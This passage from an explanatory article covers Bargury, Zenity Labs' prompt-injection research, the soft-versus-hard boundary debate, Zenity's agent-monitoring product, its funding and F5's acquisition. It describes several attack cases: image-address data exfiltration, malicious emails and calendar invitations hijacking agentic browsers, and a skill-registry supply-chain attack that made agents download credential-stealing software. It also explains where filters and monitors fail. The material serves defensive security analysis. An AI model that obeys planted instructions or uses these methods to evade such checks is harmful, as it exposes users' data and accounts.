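Daniel Miessler gave the best reply, though he was answering a different researcher, Joseph Thacker. In *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, Miessler (2025) argued that a weakness without a patch is still a vulnerability. His example was the Pope, who has to walk among crowds. That exposure is a weakness even if the Pope accepts it as part of the job, and calling it one keeps people looking for other ways to do the job. Similarly, if engineers decide that language models can't tell instructions from data, they may stop looking for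 designs that can. Miessler agreed that bug bounty programmes should ask for a demonstrated impact, since reports of injection alone were overwhelming the staff who review them, and this puts him fairly close to Bargury in practice.

The comparison with malware also has a weak point. A file's fingerprint identifies malware without containing it, but a published prompt is the attack itself, and rewording it slightly would avoid an exact match.

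The Cline case supports both sides. The attacker used material that Khan had left in public, and that risk is the usual reason for keeping attacks private. But Khan had reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January and followed up several times without an answer. Cline fixed it about half an hour after he published, but by then the attacker already had the means to publish the bad release. Cline's mistake was architectural, so even by Bargury's rule Khan was right to report it privately first.

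### Soft and hard boundaries

Bargury set out his main argument, which is about defence, in Zenity Labs' *Why Aren't We Making Any Progress In Security From AI* in July 2025. He distinguishes soft boundaries from hard ones. A soft boundary depends on a model that a company has trained or told to ignore planted instructions, or on a second model that screens what the first one reads. A hard boundary is ordinary software that makes an action impossible unless the software has a bug.

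For example, an assistant can leak data by displaying an image from an attacker's website, because the image's address can contain the stolen text and the user's browser sends that address to the site. Microsoft Copilot didn't display such images, and ChatGPT displayed them only after checking that the address had come from the user. Bargury also suggested dividing the work between agents, so that the one that searches company files can't start a web search.

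He objects to soft boundaries because they work only most of the time, and attackers can keep trying. Suppose a filter stops 99.999% of injections and each attempt is independent. An attacker who makes 100,000 attempts then has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Real attackers also learn from their failures, although a vendor can notice thousands of attempts and block the account.

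Bargury's team soon showed that hard boundaries can fail too. Three weeks after he described ChatGPT's check on image addresses, they presented an attack that sent stolen keys out of ChatGPT through an invisible image. He had also written that nobody could inject instructions into Einstein through customer records, because it didn't read the results of its own searches. Their August attack did exactly that to customers who had switched on an optional action. Bargury had allowed for such failures by adding "until someone finds a bypass" to each example. When a hard boundary fails, the vendor can find and repair the particular bug, but a model that resists one wording of an attack may still follow the next.

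The strongest hope for soft boundaries is that models will become good enough to enforce them. Bargury acknowledged this and noted that scores on the relevant benchmarks were rising. At OpenAI's security research conference in 2025, an audience member asked how people should deploy agents with dangerous tools if even 99.999% protection wasn't enough. As Bargury later recalled, the answer was that they shouldn't deploy agents that could do real harm, but that some of OpenAI's research might solve prompt injection completely. When Miessler asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that year, Altman was less hopeful and thought a solution would take a fundamental advance in computer science.

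Bargury conceded the main objection to hard boundaries, that they make agents less useful. An agent that can't act on anything it reads in an email is safer, but it can't book the flight the email asks for. He compared the approach to a surgeon removing a whole organ as a precaution, and said vendors under commercial pressure had already dropped several such limits. Commenting on SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say*, he endorsed another speaker's advice to "assume prompt injection". In practice, a company would design each agent expecting that someone will eventually take it over, and limit what it could do then.

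### Browsers and skills in 2026

Zenity's 2026 research tested the argument on agentic browsers, in which an AI agent reads pages and clicks for the user. Ordinary browsers follow the same-origin policy, a rule that stops one website from reading another. An agent can bypass this protection by reading a malicious message on one site and then following the attacker's instructions on another site where the user is logged in.

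Zenity Labs called the problem PleaseFix and first disclosed it in March for Perplexity's Comet, according to SiliconANGLE's *Zenity warns of inherent security risks in agentic browsers* (2026). In August, Bargury and his colleague Stav Cohen presented attacks on five products at Black Hat. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reports that a malicious email led Claude in Chrome to extract Gmail data and compromise the user's Slack account. A calendar invitation gave the researchers access to local files and a password manager through Comet. Some vendors issued fixes, while others replied that the products were working as intended.

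The abstract of *PleaseFix* says that these browsers relied mainly on safety training, a soft boundary, and that hard limits in some of them, such as fixed filters and human approval, made the researchers' work difficult. The researchers got past those limits too and worked with vendors on improvements. Their account is decent evidence for hard boundaries, since they were trying to break them, but it doesn't show how often either kind of defence fails in ordinary use.

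At the same conference, Bargury and Sharbat presented research on malicious skills. A skill is a packaged set of instructions that teaches an agent a task. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, published under Bargury's name, describes an attacker who copied the skills of a popular AI tool and listed them on a public registry. The copies were clean when installs began on 5 July. Six days later the attacker added instructions that led agents to download a program that steals passwords and keys.

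The registry's counters passed 1.7 million installs in total, but they didn't count unique users, so the number of victims is unknown. GitHub and Vercel, which runs the registry, removed the skills within 12 hours of Zenity's report. Other researchers had caught the same attacker's ordinary software packages within two hours, while the malicious skills stayed up for three weeks.

Zenity (2026) responded by applying the comparison with malware. It launched AI Total, a free service that gives a skill to a live agent in an isolated environment stocked with fake passwords and files, then records what the agent does. This can catch a skill that looks harmless but downloads its harmful part later. Malware authors have long written programs that hide their harmful behavior when they detect such an environment, and skill authors could try the same. They could also change a skill after it passes,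 as this attacker did after the first installs.

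## Zenity's change of product, its funding and its sale to F5

AI Total is very different from the low-code scanner that Zenity started with in 2021. The company moved from one to the other gradually, by monitoring more and more of what employees built.

### From low-code applications to agents

By about 2024, Kliger was counting copilots and agents alongside apps and automations when he described Zenity's biggest customer. Zenity was selling protection for Microsoft's Copilot by August of that year, and in October it said its next funding round was for securing "agentic AI". Globes' *Israeli AI security co Zenity raises $125m* (2026) described a platform built for AI agents and didn't mention low-code. What Zenity said it sold therefore changed mainly in 2024, about a year after Bargury began writing about AI and low-code together.

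Kliger's account of the company changed with its product. In August 2026 he said that he and Bargury had founded Zenity on the belief that software development was no longer reserved for highly skilled engineers, which fits the 2021 product well. In December he told Globes that "we built our platform around agents", which can only be true of the later version.

The old product was a good starting point for the new one because many of the first agents inside companies were low-code applications with the same faults as the expense app. Zenity already had software that listed such applications and checked what they could access.

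Most of the company's revenue came after the change. Zenity tripled its revenue in each of the past two years and was on track to triple it again in 2026, according to Globes. If so, its 2026 revenue would be about 27 times that of 2023. These are the company's own figures, and fast growth is easier from a small base, but low-code security alone seems never to have been a big business for Zenity.

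### What the product observes and blocks

The first part of the product is an inventory. Deutscher (2026), in *F5 to acquire AI agent security specialist Zenity for $700M*, explains that the software maps the AI agents in a company's network and logs each one's configuration, tools and data. It then flags weak points, such as an agent that runs on insecure infrastructure or can modify a database it only needs to read. The 2021 product did much the same for applications, and the database example resembles the problem in Bargury's Microsoft patent on excess permissions.

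The second part works while the agent is running. An administrator describes in plain language what agents must not do, and an AI assistant turns this into a rule. The software checks every action against these rules and blocks the action or shuts down the agent, depending on how serious the breach is. The Jerusalem Post reports that the software can also modify an action before the agent carries it out. Afterwards, administrators can see the reasoning steps that led to the breach, along with the application and user session that started the agent.

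In Bargury's terms, a rule of this kind can be a hard or soft boundary. Suppose an administrator writes that the customer service agent must never email customer records outside the company. If the assistant turns this into ordinary code that checks the recipient's address, an attacker can't get around it by rewording a prompt. If the assistant instead writes instructions for a second model to judge whether each email breaks the rule, the attacker can try to trick that model too.

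Fixed rules also have trouble with actions that are normally allowed. An agent that pays invoices must be able to pay suppliers, but a forged email might cause it to pay the wrong one. A rule that allows payments only to approved accounts would stop this, but someone has to anticipate the problem and write the rule. Zenity tries to cover such cases by learning what each agent is for and judging whether an action fits that purpose, which is more flexible than a list of rules but more likely to produce mistakes.

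The product also depends on other companies' platforms. Otto explains that Zenity enforces its rules through integrations with the platforms that agents run on, so its control extends only as far as each platform allows, and agents rarely stay on one. Zenity can block an action if the platform checks with it first, but if the platform only supplies a log afterwards, Zenity can raise an alarm when the data may already be gone.

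### Funding

Zenity raised money in four rounds:

| Round | Date | Amount | Lead investors | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 2021 | $5 million | Vertex Ventures and UpWest | $15 million |
| Series A | 2023 | $16.5 million | Intel Capital | Undisclosed |
| Series B | October 2024 | $38 million | Third Point Ventures and DTCP | Undisclosed |
| Series C | August 2026 | $125 million | Norwest | $500 million |

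The rounds add up to $184.5 million, which matches the $185 million that Globes cites from PitchBook, a database of private companies. About two thirds of the money came in the last round, four months before the sale. Intel Capital's *Zenity Raises $125 Million* lists SoftBank Vision Fund 2, Qumra Capital and the venture arms of Hitachi and LG among the new investors. It also quotes Assaf Harel, a partner at Norwest, who said Zenity had started early and had the most successful deployments among Fortune 1000 companies. Norwest had just invested, so his assessment is partly promotion, though Zenity did start early.

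Vertex, which owns about 15% of Zenity, stands to make 20 to 30 times its seed investment, according to Globes. The sale price is more than 45 times the seed valuation, but later funding rounds diluted the early investors' shares.

### The sale to F5

F5 signed the agreement on 3 December 2026. It put the price at about $700 million, while Globes reported $750 million in cash and $150 million in stock. The figures probably differ mostly because they include different things. According to KBY Technologies' *F5 Zenity Acquisition*, F5's price leaves out the extra shares it will give Zenity's staff to encourage them to stay, and these may be the $150 million in stock. F5 also stated its price on a "cash-free, debt-free basis", which normally means the buyer pays extra for any cash the company holds. The company had raised $125 million in August, so F5 could plausibly be paying another $50 million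 for Zenity's cash.

This explanation doesn't fit the Jerusalem Post's report, which adds the retention shares to a price of $900 million, for a total near $1 billion. F5's figure is the safest one for the price of Zenity itself, since F5 gave it to its shareholders in a formal filing.

How much the founders will receive is also uncertain. Globes reports that Bargury and Kliger each own 10% and will each get about $100 million in cash, plus tens of millions in shares. Those amounts seem too high, because 10% of even a $900 million price is $90 million. The newspaper's Hebrew version, Gilead's *אקזיט סייבר* (2026), gives about $100 million each in cash and shares combined, which is much closer to that figure.

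F5 expects about $20 million in revenue from Zenity in its 2027 financial year, which ends in September. If the deal closes between January and March, as planned, the $20 million would cover six to nine months, implying annual revenue of roughly $27 million to $40 million. F5 is therefore paying about 18 to 26 times a year's revenue, mainly for growth it hopes to see. It expects the purchase to lower its profit margin by about a percentage point in 2027, and Deutscher reports that margins should not start growing again until fiscal 2029.

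F5 is buying Zenity because each company has something the other lacks. Traffic between agents and the applications, APIs and models they use passes through F5's products, which can therefore stop a request without an agent platform's cooperation. But F5's products can't easily assess whether the request makes sense. "A perfectly valid request can still be the wrong action," Anand wrote in a blog post that Otto quotes. F5's controls would use Zenity's record of what each agent is supposed to do to identify normal behavior, and F5's traffic data would help train Zenity's models.

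In Anand's example, a calendar invitation contains a hidden instruction, and he wants the agent to read the invitation and do its job while F5's software blocks the instruction. This is harder than he makes it sound, because the software has to recognise the instruction, and other filters keep failing to do that. It would be safer to let the agent read anything but block it from sending files to an unfamiliar address. F5 can do that for traffic that passes through its products, but an agent that opens a private file on an employee's laptop may produce no such traffic until it sends the contents somewhere.

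F5 had already bought CalypsoAI, to test and protect models, and SurePath AI, to find out which AI tools employees use. Alspach (2026) reports in *F5 CEO On Massive AI Security Opportunity* that F5 launched a combined AI security platform in late June. In its news release about Zenity, carried by Targeted News Service, F5 promised to protect users, models and agents "with one set of controls". KBY Technologies is sceptical and advises customers to expect separate consoles and licences until F5 shows otherwise.

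The sale may also complicate Zenity's relationship with Microsoft. According to Futurum, an analyst firm cited by KBY Technologies, Zenity has ties to Copilot Studio and supplies data for Microsoft's risk scores for agents. After the sale, Zenity will belong to F5, which competes with Microsoft in security. Microsoft could limit Zenity's access or build the same features itself.

As of 6 December the deal hadn't closed and still needed regulatory approval. InsiderPost's *F5 to acquire Zenity for $700 million* (2026), an automated summary of F5's filings, says completion doesn't depend on F5 getting the loan of up to $500 million it plans to use. Zenity has about 260 employees, 160 of them in Israel, according to The Jerusalem Post. Coverage of the deal doesn't mention a role for Bargury at F5. The retention shares suggest that F5 wants Zenity's staff to stay, and buyers usually want to keep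 a technical founder in particular.

### Bargury's commercial interest

Bargury owns about a tenth of Zenity, which sells protection against the attacks he publicises. A talk that frightens security chiefs about Copilot also advertises Zenity, even if he doesn't mention the product. Research is a sizeable part of the business. According to Otto, Zenity Labs has more than 30 threat researchers, which is over a tenth of the company's staff.

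Zenity also runs a conference, the AI Agent Security Summit, which announced Bargury as a keynote speaker in May 2026. An event like this lets security teams and researchers share what they know, and gives Zenity an audience of possible customers. The keynote is weak evidence of his standing among other researchers, because his own company runs the event. His Black Hat talks are better evidence, since a review board outside Zenity selects them.

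Bargury's stake in Zenity is a weak reason to doubt that the attacks work, because he published recordings and tools, OpenAI and Microsoft paid him for findings, and researchers with no stake in the company broke the same kinds of product. It is a better reason to check his claims about how new or common the attacks are, which have held up less well than his other claims.

F5's announcement cited an April 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, in which 47% of organisations reported a security incident involving AI agents in the previous year. This figure is also hard to interpret without knowing what the survey counted as an incident, which could be anything from stolen data to a minor error such as an agent emailing the wrong colleague.

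### Schulhoff's criticism of the industry

Sander Schulhoff, who runs HackAPrompt, a competition in tricking language models, criticised the AI security industry on Lenny's Podcast in December 2025, focusing on two products. One is automated red teaming, in which one AI system attacks another to find its weaknesses. Schulhoff argued that customers learn little from it because attackers can trick every current model, so it always finds weaknesses. The other is guardrails, which screen a model's inputs and outputs. He said they don't work. There are so many possible prompts that a guardrail that catches 99% of attacks still leaves an attacker practically unlimited choices.

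Schulhoff had evidence for this. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a paper he wrote with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested twelve published defences. Attacks adapted to each defence beat most of them more than 90% of the time. He sells training in AI red teaming, so he has a commercial interest too, but he mostly advised using ordinary security, which means limiting what an AI system can reach and assuming that someone will trick it.

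Bargury had made nearly the same argument about soft boundaries five months earlier. That counts in his favour, since a founder who only wanted to sell filters wouldn't tell customers that they fail. But the argument wasn't entirely against his interest, because Zenity sells an inventory of agents and control over their actions, and criticism of prompt filters mostly hurts other companies.

Schulhoff questioned whether the products on sale reduce the danger, and the demonstrations and vendor fixes also don't fully answer that question. They show that the danger is real, which he never disputed, but breaking into Microsoft's agent doesn't show that Zenity's software would have stopped the break-in.

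His criticism applies mainly to the models Zenity uses to judge whether an action fits an agent's purpose. An attacker can try to make a harmful action look routine, and can try again after failing. F5 stresses this part of the product most, because it is supposed to catch actions that are permitted but wrong. The criticism hardly applies to the inventory or the warnings about excess permissions, which help companies follow his own advice. It also mostly doesn't apply to fixed rules about actions, when the platform lets Zenity enforce them, because a cleverly worded prompt doesn't change where an email is going.

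The criticism applies more directly to F5. F5 says the platform Zenity is joining includes AI Red Team and AI Guardrails, which look very much like the two products Schulhoff had in mind. Zenity's part would be easier to judge if outside researchers could attack agents it protects and publish the results, as Bargury's team did with Copilot Studio.
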